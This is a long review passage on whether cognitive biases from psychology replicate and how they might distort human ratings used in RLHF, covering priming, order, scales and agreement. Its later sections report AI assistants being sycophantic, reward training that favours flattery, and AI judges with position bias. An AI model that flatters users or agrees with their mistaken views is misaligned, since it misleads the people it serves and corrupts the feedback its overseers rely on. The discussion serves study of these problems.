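In a standard test of semantic priming, people see a word followed by a string of letters and decide whether the string is a real word. They respond faster to "nurse" after "doctor" than after an unrelated word. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, a paper about behavioural priming, contrasts its own null results with this effect, which researchers have directly replicated many times. Semantic priming experiments often put each person through many trials in every condition, so researchers can compare each person's responses across conditions and detect small differences.

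*Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025), the largest recent test, analysed data from 25,163 people in 19 languages, following a plan the journal had accepted in advance. People again responded faster to pairs of related words, and the effect appeared to vary between languages.

Semantic priming therefore survived replication, but it changes how quickly people recognise a word, usually by a few hundredths of a second. A rater who recognises "nurse" slightly sooner has no obvious reason to prefer a different answer.

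### Changing attitudes and conduct

The best-known experiment on behavioural priming dates from 1996. Bargh, Chen and Burrows asked students to make sentences out of jumbled words. For half of the students, these included words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". In each of two experiments with 30 students, those who had seen the old-age words took about a second longer to walk down a corridor afterwards. In 2012 Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors and found no difference. In a follow-up, people walked more slowly after the old-age words only if the experimenters expected them to, which suggests that the experimenters were unintentionally influencing them.

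In another famous study, people who had just thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia quiz than people who had thought about football hooligans. Twenty-three laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,493 people for a 2018 report and found a difference of 0.14 points.

In the two Many Labs projects, Klein and colleagues tested several more cues of this kind.

| Cue | Supposed effect | Original d | Replication d | People in replication |
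|---|---|---|---|---|
| American flag in photographs | More conservative views | 0.50 | 0.03 | 4,896 |
| Faint banknotes behind a web form | More support for the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 6,333 |
| Words about heat | More concern about global warming | 0.31 | −0.03 | 4,204 |
| Copying out a story of wrongdoing | Greater desire for cleaning products | 1.02 | 0.00 | 7,001 |
| A passage describing nature as orderly | More willingness to pursue a goal | 0.49 | −0.02 | 6,506 |
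| A font that is hard to read | More careful reasoning | 0.63 | −0.03 | 2,580 |
| Calling people "consumers" | Less trust in them | 0.87 | 0.12 | 6,608 |

The first six effects failed to replicate. Some had rested on very little evidence. The cleaning-product result came from 27 people, and the original data on the flag were compatible with any effect size (d) from 0.01 to 0.99. The study of heat words was larger, with 300 workers on Mechanical Turk.

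Other tasks in the same session could have masked the effect of a subtle cue, so Klein and colleagues separately analyzed people who saw the flag or the banknotes first. They still found no effect. They also tested conditions that the flag researchers had proposed, such as how strongly people identified as American, and none of them made the effect appear.

For the flag, the upper limit of the 99% confidence interval is d = 0.10, so any remaining effect corresponds to a bias b of at most about 0.18. A bias that size would turn an even split between two answers into 54.5% to 45.5%. For the banknotes, the upper limit is d = 0.04, enough to move an even split to about 52% to 48%.

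In the replication of the font study, people solved logic problems about equally well in pale grey italics and in ordinary black type. The original researchers thought that a hard-to-read font would signal difficulty and make people think harder. Given the replication, developers have little reason to use such a font to slow down careless raters.

### The word "consumers"

One cue did have an effect in the replications. In the original experiment, 77 people read about a water shortage and rated how far they trusted others to use less water. Calling everyone involved "consumers" instead of "individuals" lowered the average rating from 5.33 to 4.08 on a seven-point scale. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, it lowered the average from 4.10 to 3.92. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size (d) was 0.12, down from 0.87. Four related measures, such as how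 responsible people felt for the shortage, also moved in the expected direction, by 0.12 or less.

The verdict for this effect is "shrank", though it may not be priming. The word "consumers" described the people whose behaviour participants had to predict, so participants could reasonably have taken it as a hint about how those people see themselves, as they might with the framing effects discussed earlier. If they did, the only cue in the table that worked was also the only one that was part of the question. The flag, by contrast, had nothing to do with the political questions that followed it.

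### Is the failure of behavioural priming exaggerated?

Money priming has had the most determined defence. After Rohrer and colleagues found no significant effect of money reminders in a series of experiments, the psychologist Kathleen Vohs replied that the effect probably depends on circumstances. Some of the original participants were students at the University of Chicago, which is famous for economics, and they may have had unusually positive views of money. Vohs also argued that the literature, by then 165 studies on topics from helpfulness to the fear of death, contained too many successes for all of them to be flukes.

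Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, examined whether the successful money-priming studies were a fair sample. Selective reporting makes small experiments show larger effects than big ones, and the early studies had this pattern. Many of their results were also only just statistically significant. The replications by Rohrer and colleagues and by Many Labs 1 showed no sign of selective reporting.

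The early studies also produced too many significant results, 12 out of 14 (86%). Even if the effect were as large as their average estimate, experiments of their size should have detected it only 55% of the time, or in about eight cases out of 14. The chance of getting 12 or more would be roughly 2%. After including the studies on Vohs's list and correcting for selection, Vadillo and colleagues estimated that a typical significant study had only about an 18% chance of reaching significance.

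Each of these methods has weaknesses. Small studies can show larger effects without selective reporting, for instance because researchers recruit more people when they expect a small effect. A few results were also strong enough that selective reporting alone may not explain them. But Vadillo and colleagues used four methods with different assumptions, and all four pointed towards selective reporting. Special circumstances might explain why a real effect disappears in some places, but they don't show that the effect was real.

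More recent meta-analyses are more favorable to priming. In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Money Priming* (2019), Lodder and colleagues combined 246 experiments and found an average effect of 0.31, but also clear signs of publication bias. In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai and colleagues combined 351 studies of many kinds of prime and found an average d of 0.37, which changed little when they adjusted for possible bias.

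An average of 0.37 is hard to reconcile with the large replications, which would almost certainly have detected effects of that size. The adjustments may not remove all of the selection, since they rely on estimates of how many null results are missing. Or some primes may work, and the large projects happened to test ones that don't. Both explanations could be partly true. A developer still could not assume that any particular cue influences raters, because the average covers very different cues and outcomes.

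Even if the defenders are right that some incidental cues change attitudes, these cues would have little influence on most RLHF comparisons. A banner at the top of the screen appears with both answers, so it can change the verdict only if it makes one answer more attractive than the other, as a flag might when the answers differ in their politics. Cues in the raters' surroundings, such as a television in the next room, vary from person to person and would mostly add random error. The remaining risk is a cue that every rater sees and that favours one kind of answer. The best estimates for the cues that Klein and colleagues tested suggest treating this bias as zero, as with the incidental numbers in the anchoring experiments.

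### Checking for errors before giving a score

The AI papers that warn of priming use the term more broadly. Gautam and Srinath, for example, worry that instructions may prime raters for or against certain content. But instructions tell raters what to look for. If a guideline describes insults in detail and raters then notice more insults, they are doing what the guideline asked. The guideline may still be bad, but we don't need priming research to explain its effect.

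The same issue arises with an experiment that seems to show priming directly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had online workers judge product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group first checked each text for a list of errors, including false statements, repetition and needless refusals, then gave an overall score. In an appendix, the researchers report that overall scores correlated more closely with almost every type of error in the group that had checked for errors. They call this a priming effect and cite Bargh, one of the psychologists behind the walking experiment.

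But the two groups did not have the same information. The checkers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, while the other group's instructions didn't mention looking anything up. A checker who finds a false claim in a summary should score that summary lower. The checkers were also asked to explain in writing any criteria they used that weren't on the list, which implies that the listed errors were the main things to consider.

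The correlations would probably have differed even if checking had changed nobody's opinion. The checkers supplied both their scores and their error marks, but for the other group, Hosking and colleagues had to compare one set of people's scores with another set's error marks. Suppose that half of the texts contain an error, that each rater notices it 60% of the time, and that everyone who notices takes a point off. A rater's own marks and scores then correlate perfectly, but one rater's marks and another's scores correlate at only 0.43, because the two raters often notice errors in different texts. Averaging four raters on each side raises this to 0.75, which is still below a perfect correlation even though the example involves no priming.

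A replication in Many Labs 2 avoids both problems. In 1991 Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The answers were more closely correlated when the relationship question came first (0.67 against 0.32), supposedly because it brought the relationship to mind. This is similar to asking about errors before overall quality, except that everyone answers both questions and nobody learns anything new from the first one. With 7,460 people, Klein and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, with correlations of 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second. Among people who answered these questions before any others, both correlations were 0.41. This suggests that bringing a topic to mind is not enough to make it count for more.

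In the study by Hosking and colleagues, checking for errors barely changed the average score across the four models and the human-written texts, which was 3.65 without checking and 3.59 with it. But the order of the models changed. Raters who had not checked for errors gave Falcon 40B the highest score, 3.79, against 3.76 for MPT 30B. Raters who had checked gave MPT 3.77 and Falcon 3.66, and they had found fewer errors in MPT's texts than in Falcon's in eight of the ten categories. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if raters took the errors they found into account when scoring.

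Developers may well want this effect. In the main part of the study, false statements lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. A checklist could encourage raters to give accuracy more weight, but it won't help with errors they fail to notice, which were more common in texts that sounded confident.

### Watching the agent drive first

The other experiment used a video as the prime. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) told people that their preferences would help to improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, one car was quicker and the other more cautious, for example by staying behind a slow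 vehicle instead of overtaking it.

Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of those to make the groups equal. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would have the stronger preference for cautious driving about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the crash may have made people more cautious, the good driving may have made them less cautious, or both.

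The size of the effect is uncertain because Dandekar and colleagues kept only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident, and people gave those answers after seeing the video. If the crash made people more confident about choosing the cautious car, or less confident about choosing the quick one, this filter would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Dandekar and colleagues' own theory explains the result without priming, although they call the videos priming. They propose that raters judge an action partly by what they expect the agent to do next. Overtaking is a good idea only if the driver is skilled enough to stay in lane. Suppose the time saved by overtaking is worth 1 and a crash is worth −20. A rater who puts the risk of a crash at 1% values overtaking at 0.79 and, at β = 1, prefers it to waiting 69% of the time. A rater who puts the risk at 10% values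 it at −1.1 and prefers it 25% of the time. Neither rater is biased, because they apply the same standards and differ only in their estimates of the risk.

The video was also relevant to the question, unlike the flag and the banknotes. The researchers presented it as showing how this car drives, then asked which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the written replies for how safe people seemed to think the car was, and the scores were lower after the crash. This suggests that the video changed people's beliefs about the car, as evidence should.

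The crash might also have made people think about accidents in general, and the group that saw it contained the most people who said they would not ride in a self-driving car. But someone who has just watched one self-driving car crash could reasonably become warier of others. To test whether the crash primed people or informed them, researchers could show some people the same crash and tell them it involved an unrelated car with a human driver. If those people also became more cautious about self-driving cars, priming would be the better explanation.

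Developers should keep incidental cues away from raters, but if the video is information, they should show raters more of it, provided that it is accurate, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend. They tested whether accurate beliefs help, using simulated raters and an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent always moved as intended, training on preferences from raters who knew this gave an average score of 7.92, against 3.47 when the raters believed that half of its moves were random. When half of the moves really were random, training on preferences from raters who knew this gave a better score than training on preferences from raters who assumed perfect control (−7.36 against −8.45). Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested.

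Videos of an AI's past behaviour probably matter more when raters judge the early steps of a long task, such as a plan for rewriting a company's software, than when they compare two finished chatbot answers, which leave the AI nothing more to get wrong. A rater who has seen the AI carry out similar plans can judge whether this one is too ambitious. If the developer shows only the successes, the raters' preferences will suit a more capable AI than the one in training.

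## Do order, rating scales and side-by-side comparison change the verdict?

Developers who collect ratings choose whether raters see one answer or two, which comes first, and what scale they use. Large replications confirm that judging things one at a time instead of side by side can reverse a verdict, and that the range of a scale influences answers. The evidence that order matters is weaker. The Many Labs projects retested three effects of question or wording order, and two of them did not appear in the original direction. People comparing AI answers also show little preference for either position.

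### Judging one answer at a time

Hsee (1998) asked 83 people to imagine a goodbye gift from a friend. Some imagined a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. People rated the scarf as more generous, at an average of 5.63 against 5.00 for the coat on a scale from 0 to 6. In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues repeated this with 7,646 people and prices adjusted for inflation, and the scarf averaged 5.50 against 4.61 for the coat. The effect size (d) was 0.78, against 0.69 in the original, so this less-is-better effect survived replication.

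Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. A conference talk about the project, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives effect sizes of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. The less-is-better effect appeared all three times, although the second estimate was less than half the original.

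Hsee's explanation is that people who judge something alone rely on features that are easy to judge that way, even if other features matter more. It is hard to tell whether $55 is generous, but easy to see that it is cheap for a coat. In another of the 1998 experiments, a set of 24 intact dishes seemed better than one with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones.

The scarf and the coat are a poor parallel for RLHF, because a reward model mainly has to rank answers to the same prompt. If raters are generous to every answer to an easy question, the differences between those answers stay the same. The dishes are a closer parallel. If one answer gives five good tips and another gives the same five, two more good ones and a clumsy one, a rater who sees only the second will notice the clumsy tip, while a rater who sees only the first may not realise anything is missing. Scoring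 answers separately could therefore teach a model to write short, tidy answers that leave out useful material. The lower score isn't always a mistake, though, because a user may act on a bad tip, whereas a buyer can throw away a broken dish.

This matters for KTO, which can learn from answers that raters have labelled one at a time. None of these experiments tested the effect on AI outputs. A developer could do so by having some raters score answers separately and others compare the same answers in pairs, then checking how often the ranking reverses.

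### Comparing answers side by side

In Hsee's experiments, the effect reversed when people saw both options together, which suggests that comparison protects raters from it. The replication gave weaker support for this reversal. Comparison may also cause distinction bias, in which people who see two options together overestimate how much the difference between them will matter later.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) tested side-by-side comparison with scenarios about selling 80, 160 or 240 books. Predicted happiness differed more between the scenarios when people saw them together than when each person saw only one. Seeing scenarios together did not exaggerate differences in kind in the same way. *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the overall result as mixed.

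Chatbot users normally see one answer, so a rater who compares two may reward a small difference in quantity that no user would notice, such as ten examples instead of eight. But a rater who scores each answer separately may miss what it leaves out.

Comparison picks up distinctions that scores miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then said which was better. When the scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. Raters saw both answers while scoring, so the result shows how coarse a five-point scale is, not what happens when people see answers separately. They also could not call two valid answers equally good, which may have led them to express some preferences they otherwise would not have.

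### Asking for the worse answer

A developer might ask raters for the worse of two answers, hoping they will pay more attention to flaws. A 1993 experiment by Shafir seemed to support this idea. He asked 170 people to decide a custody case between an average parent and an "extreme" one, who had stronger good and bad points. The extreme parent was named by 64% of those asked who should get custody and by 55% of those asked who should be denied it. If the questions were equivalent, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir concluded that good features count for more when people choose and bad ones when they reject.

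Klein and colleagues gave the case to 7,901 people in Many Labs 2. This time 45.5% awarded custody to the extreme parent and 47.6% denied it, a total of 93%. The effect size went from 0.35 to −0.13, a small reversal. In 2021 another team repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two produced results like the original, two produced the opposite and four showed no effect. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting* records both replications as failures.

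Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that several of the original details no longer seemed good or bad in the way they once did. With updated details, they fully replicated the 1993 findings. Their objection to reusing old materials is reasonable, but Shafir ran the original study, so an independent test of the new versions would carry more weight. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, favours a different theory, in which differences between options count for more when people choose than when they reject.

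The original finding failed to replicate, though it is unclear whether better materials would revive it. The Many Labs 2 result suggests that an answer with big strengths and big flaws might win 45.5% of comparisons when raters pick the better answer, and 52.4% when they pick the worse one and the other wins. Asking which answer is worse could therefore change a close verdict, but it would favour the flawed answer, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted. Asking raters directly about flaws seems more promising.

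### Scales, yes-or-no questions and extra options

People infer what is normal from the options on a scale. In Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues asked 5,899 people how much television they watched each day. One group's options ranged from half an hour or less to over two and a half hours. The other group's ranged from two and a half hours or less to over four and a half. People given the higher range were more likely to report watching for over two and a half hours. The effect size was 0.49, nearly the same as the original study's 0.50. On the usual conversion, the odds of such a report were about 2.4 times as high with the higher range.

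Raters who are unsure how many errors an answer contains might use the options in the same way. If they rate every answer on the same scale, the resulting shift may do little harm. But if a developer combines ratings from two projects with different scales, answers from one project may look worse than equally good answers from the other.

Acquiescence, or habitual agreement, could affect questions such as "Is this answer accurate?" It has little room to affect a comparison, where neither choice means "yes". Neither Many Labs project tested it directly. The old survey on speeches against democracy doesn't show it either, because habitual agreement would have led more people to say "yes" to forbidding the speeches than "no" to allowing them, and the opposite happened.

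If acquiescence does affect raters, reversing the question for half of them would largely cancel it. Suppose that 60% of raters think an answer is accurate, but 10% of all raters, whatever they think, say yes to any question. Then 64% of those asked whether the answer is accurate will say yes, and so will 46% of those asked whether it is inaccurate. If the 54% who say no to the second question are counted as votes for accuracy, the average is 59%, close to the true 60%.

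A decoy is a third option that changes how people choose between the other two. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Eickhoff that produced this effect in people judging search results, using an interface he had designed for the purpose. The Many Labs projects did not test decoys, so they give no estimate of the effect's size. Comparing only two answers avoids the problem, but some developers ask raters to rank several at once.

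Decoys would also violate an assumption of the Boltzmann model. When that model covers more than two options, the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B depends only on their own rewards:

P(A)/P(B) = e^(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Adding answer C should therefore leave this ratio unchanged. Suppose that A and B are equally good and that C is a poor imitation of A. If C makes A look better, raters might choose A 55% of the time, B 40% and C 5%. At β = 1, a reward model fitted to these choices would score A above B by 0.32, although they are equally good.

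### Does the order of questions matter?

Klein and colleagues tested two well-known order effects in Many Labs 2, and neither replicated. Answers to the relationship question described earlier were not more closely tied to overall life satisfaction when that question came first. The second effect came from a 1978 study in which Tversky and Gati had 144 people rate how similar pairs of countries were. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first, as in "Mexico and the United States". In the replication, with 3,549 people, the effect size was 0.01, compared with 0.48 in the original. Order also made no significant difference when another 3,582 people rated how different the countries were.

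A third effect of question order survived replication and may have grown. In a 1950 study, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first said whether communist countries should admit American reporters. In the Many Labs 1 replication, Klein and colleagues asked American participants about North Korea instead of communist countries. The effect size was 0.30 across 6,276 participants in all countries, compared with 0.16 in the original study.

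The reporter questions differ from the other two because the first answer commits people to a principle that would look unfair if applied to only one side. Similarly, a rater who approves a joke about one political party may then feel obliged to approve a similar joke about another. This might make the ratings more consistent, and a developer may prefer them to the ratings people would give without the other joke in mind.

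### What came before

Rating work also has sequences, since each rater judges many items in a row. Thomas and colleagues describe three earlier studies of documents:

- Scholer and colleagues controlled the quality of the first 20 documents. Judges who had seen good ones gave lower labels to the next 28, and judges who had seen bad ones gave higher labels, a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.
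- Shokouhi and colleagues found that judges often repeated the label "perfect" or "good" after giving it to the first document of a pair.
- Carterette and Soboroff found that labelling one document relevant raised the chance of the same label for the next by 22%.

Preceding items seem to affect judgments, but not always in the same direction. Thomas and colleagues suggest that judges adjust when they notice that the next document is clearly better or worse, but tend to repeat their previous judgment when the difference is hard to see.

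In data from Bing, a judge's first label seemed to influence about the next ten. The data also show an effect of familiarity. Each time a judge saw another page from the same website, the score they gave rose by about 0.5 points out of 100, so the fifth page scored about 2 points higher than the first. A chatbot with a recognisable style might benefit in the same way if raters see it often.

### Which answer comes first?

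In the classic demonstration of a position effect, reported by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. Neither Many Labs project repeated this study or those in the two papers that Shah and colleagues cite for primacy and recency (Murphy and colleagues, 2006; Rey and colleagues, 2020). The evidence from rating work is more useful here, but it is mixed.

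Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained judges two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a glaring green one. The green page won 32% of votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. In the extended Boltzmann model, this corresponds to a bias b of about 0.29 towards the left. With that bias, the left-hand page would get 57% of the votes if the two were equally good. Among experienced judges, who gave over 50,000 labels to about 5,000 pairs, being on the left raised preference by only about 2%.

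Studies of how order affects people's verdicts on chatbot answers have mixed results, but the effects are small. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. The researchers suggest that the later answer may have made a stronger impression, or that better models may have written more of the second answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) rules out the second explanation by using data with a random order, in which people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, researchers repeated 10% of comparisons with the answers swapped, and people's verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time. Some of the remaining changes were probably ordinary inconsistency.

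AI judges seem to be more sensitive to position than people are. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, all three models favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges favoured the first answer and kept only 64.8% of their verdicts when the order changed. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore make position bias worse.

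The largest reported order effect on people comes from debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and identify the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version. The stories also varied widely in difficulty: among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest stories were the two in which the correct side spoke first. Running each story in both orders would solve this problem, but recruiting more people would not.

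### What shuffling can fix

Shuffling answers lets position effects cancel out, as in the worked example near the start. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) describes an interface that eliminated the primacy effect by deliberately reordering documents to counteract it.

| Source of bias | Does random order remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
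| Position of two answers | Yes, on average | Show each pair equally often in both orders |
| Preceding items | Mostly, if each rater gets a different sequence | Mix prompts within a session |
| Order of questions | It averages the two results | Decide which order gives the judgment you want |
| Familiarity | No | Show each model's answers equally often |
| Less-is-better | No | Show answers side by side |
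| Choosing or rejecting | No | Ask every rater the same question |
| Range of the scale | No | Use one scale throughout |
| Acquiescence | No | Reverse the question for half the raters |
| Decoys | No | Show two answers, or vary the others |

Even with shuffling, a pair that has only one rater may get the wrong label because of where the answers appeared. An even number of raters is better than three for balancing this effect, because half can see each order.

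Shuffling also has to break any link between an answer's position and the model that wrote it. If a new model's answers always appear on the left, a bias of 0.29 would give it 57% of the votes against an equally good older model. The developer might then mistake position bias for an improvement in the model.

Debates are harder to reorder than pairs of answers, because each speech responds to the ones before it. Swapping the speeches in a finished transcript would leave rebuttals to arguments that nobody had made yet. To test for order effects, a developer has to run a second debate with the other side speaking first and have different judges decide each version.

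## Do raters favour answers that agree with them or sound confident?

Shuffling answers does not remove a preference for agreement or a confident tone. People seem to miss more errors in text that sounds confident. They also favour answers that agree with the user, but this preference is weak in most of the available data and often appears where agreeing is right. To explain it, Shah and colleagues cite the false consensus effect, which replicated very well but concerns people's guesses about each other, not which of two texts they prefer.

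### What false consensus measures

Shah and colleagues link sycophancy to egocentric bias, citing a 1977 paper by Ross, Greene and House. In that study, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. They estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, then made their own choice. On average, students who chose the first option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while those who chose the other option estimated that 48.5% would choose the first.

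In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues repeated two of the stories, each with more than 7,000 participants. For a story set in a supermarket, the two groups' estimates were 69.2% and 43.4%, and the effect size (d) was 1.18, compared with 0.99 in the original. For a story about a traffic ticket, the estimates were 72.5% and 48.8%, and d was 0.95, compared with 0.80. The false consensus effect therefore survived replication and was one of the largest effects in the project.

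It isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Someone who knows nothing about how others choose still has one piece of evidence, their own choice. If they initially treat every possible split as equally likely, then by Bayes' rule they should expect 67% of people to choose as they did. Two such people who chose differently would disagree by 33 percentage points about how popular an option is, more than the gaps of 26 and 24 points in the replications. Most people know something about how others choose, so part of the gap may still be bias.

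False consensus leads to sycophancy only if people who overestimate the popularity of their views also prefer text that expresses those views, which the experiment doesn't test. The experiment is more relevant when guidelines ask raters to predict what most users would want, because raters may then mistake their own taste for everyone's.

Another gap in the argument is that sycophancy means agreeing with the user, and the rater is often someone else. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one endorses the user's opinion and the other opposes it, and raters have a bias b of 0.7 towards the answer they agree with. If 80% of raters share the user's opinion, the endorsing answer wins 60% of comparisons. If only 20% share it, the endorsing answer wins 40%. A model trained on these choices would learn to repeat the raters' majority opinion to everyone, including users who reject it. Egocentric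 bias produces sycophancy most directly when people rate answers to their own questions.

A small test in *I understand your perspective* (2026) looks more directly at whether annotators prefer arguments they agree with. Annotators read a post stating an opinion, followed by two counter-arguments, one by a person and one by a language model. For 37 of 42 posts, they chose the counter-argument they agreed with. But annotators would both agree with and choose a better argument, so the result doesn't show that they chose arguments because they already agreed with them.

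### Judging the writer by the essay

Correspondence bias, the tendency to infer people's attitudes from behaviour that their situation explains, also replicated strongly in Many Labs 2. Klein and colleagues had 7,197 people read a student's essay for or against capital punishment, then told them that the student had not chosen which side to argue. On a 15-point scale of support for capital punishment, participants still rated the writer of the favourable essay at 10.98 on average and the writer of the opposing essay at 4.45. The effect size was 1.82, compared with 2.47 for American students and 0.74 for Japanese students in the original study. In the replication, the effect was stronger among people who found the essay persuasive.

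This bias should have little effect on ordinary comparisons, where raters judge the text and the writer's beliefs don't matter. It could matter when raters judge the model itself, for instance by deciding whether a chatbot is politically neutral. If a user asks for the case for a higher minimum wage, a rater may mark the reply as biased even though the request called for one side. No one has tested whether the bias carries over to raters judging models. Developers could do so by showing some raters the reply alone and others the same reply beside an equally forceful one, written on request for the other side.

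### Confirmation bias and backfire

Confirmation bias is broader and covers how people search for evidence as well as how they judge it. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students two studies, one suggesting that capital punishment deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Supporters and opponents each found the study on their own side more convincing, and both groups reported becoming more sure of their views.

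Later studies support the biased judgments more than the polarisation. In 2019 Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on how people judge the same information when it supports or contradicts their politics. People rated it more favourably when it supported their politics, with an average correlation of 0.245, or a d of about 0.5. But Guess and Coppock found no polarisation in three large survey experiments published in 2020, one of which was on capital punishment.

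The backfire effect is the related claim that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Nyhan and Reifler reported this in 2010 for some conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and in 2019 reported that none of the issues produced backfire. The verdict for backfire is "failed". Oversight methods that show raters a critique or an opposing argument are therefore unlikely to strengthen raters' mistaken views, though raters may give the critique or argument too little weight.

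Doubting evidence that contradicts a belief can be reasonable. A chemist whose thermometer shows water boiling at 50°C at sea level should suspect the thermometer. This tendency is a problem for AI training when raters' prior beliefs are wrong, especially if many raters share the same error.

Raters may also form a belief about the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Its initial answer was right on three of the four questions. After talking to it, participants raised the probability they gave to its answer from 0.53 to 0.81 on average. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the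 model's initial answer.

That shift is not clear evidence of confirmation bias, since people who know little about a subject should move towards a source that is usually right. Participants also moved less when the model was wrong. In many of the conversations where they outdid the model, they got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They deferred to the model less and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Promising a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference. In a second study, people checked a model's answers by searching the web and grew more confident even in the wrong ones. This is more worrying than deference because the search was supposed to expose the errors.

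### Do people reward sycophancy?

Preference data gives more direct evidence than any of these psychology experiments. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recounts, they also analysed existing human preferences and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. This finding became a standard explanation of why training on human feedback produces sycophancy.

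In a larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted agreement from flattery in three collections of human choices. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

| Collection | People choosing | Preferred answer more agreeable | No difference | Preferred answer less agreeable |
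|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. In the extended Boltzmann model, these rates correspond to a bias b of about 0.36 and 0.10 respectively if the answers were otherwise equally good, but often they were not. When users made valid factual claims, so that agreeing was correct, preferred answers were again more agreeable in all three collections.

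Claims that an answer should challenge are a better test of bias, and results on them differ across the collections. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's voters are also its users, so its large figure fits the idea that people mainly reward agreement with themselves. But the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain the gap.

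*ELEPHANT* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing or recommend indirect action. Some validation is good advice, so preferring it is not clearly an error.

People do seem to like flattery directed at them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes 2025 research in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. In conversations about personal conflicts, sycophantic answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet people trusted those models more and considered them less biased. Training on users' own ratings therefore carries a greater risk of rewarding flattery than training on ratings from outsiders with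 no stake in the answer.

A model's sycophancy does not prove that its human raters were biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge in place of people. Scoring rules that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. They also tested 14 finished models without training them further. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 points.

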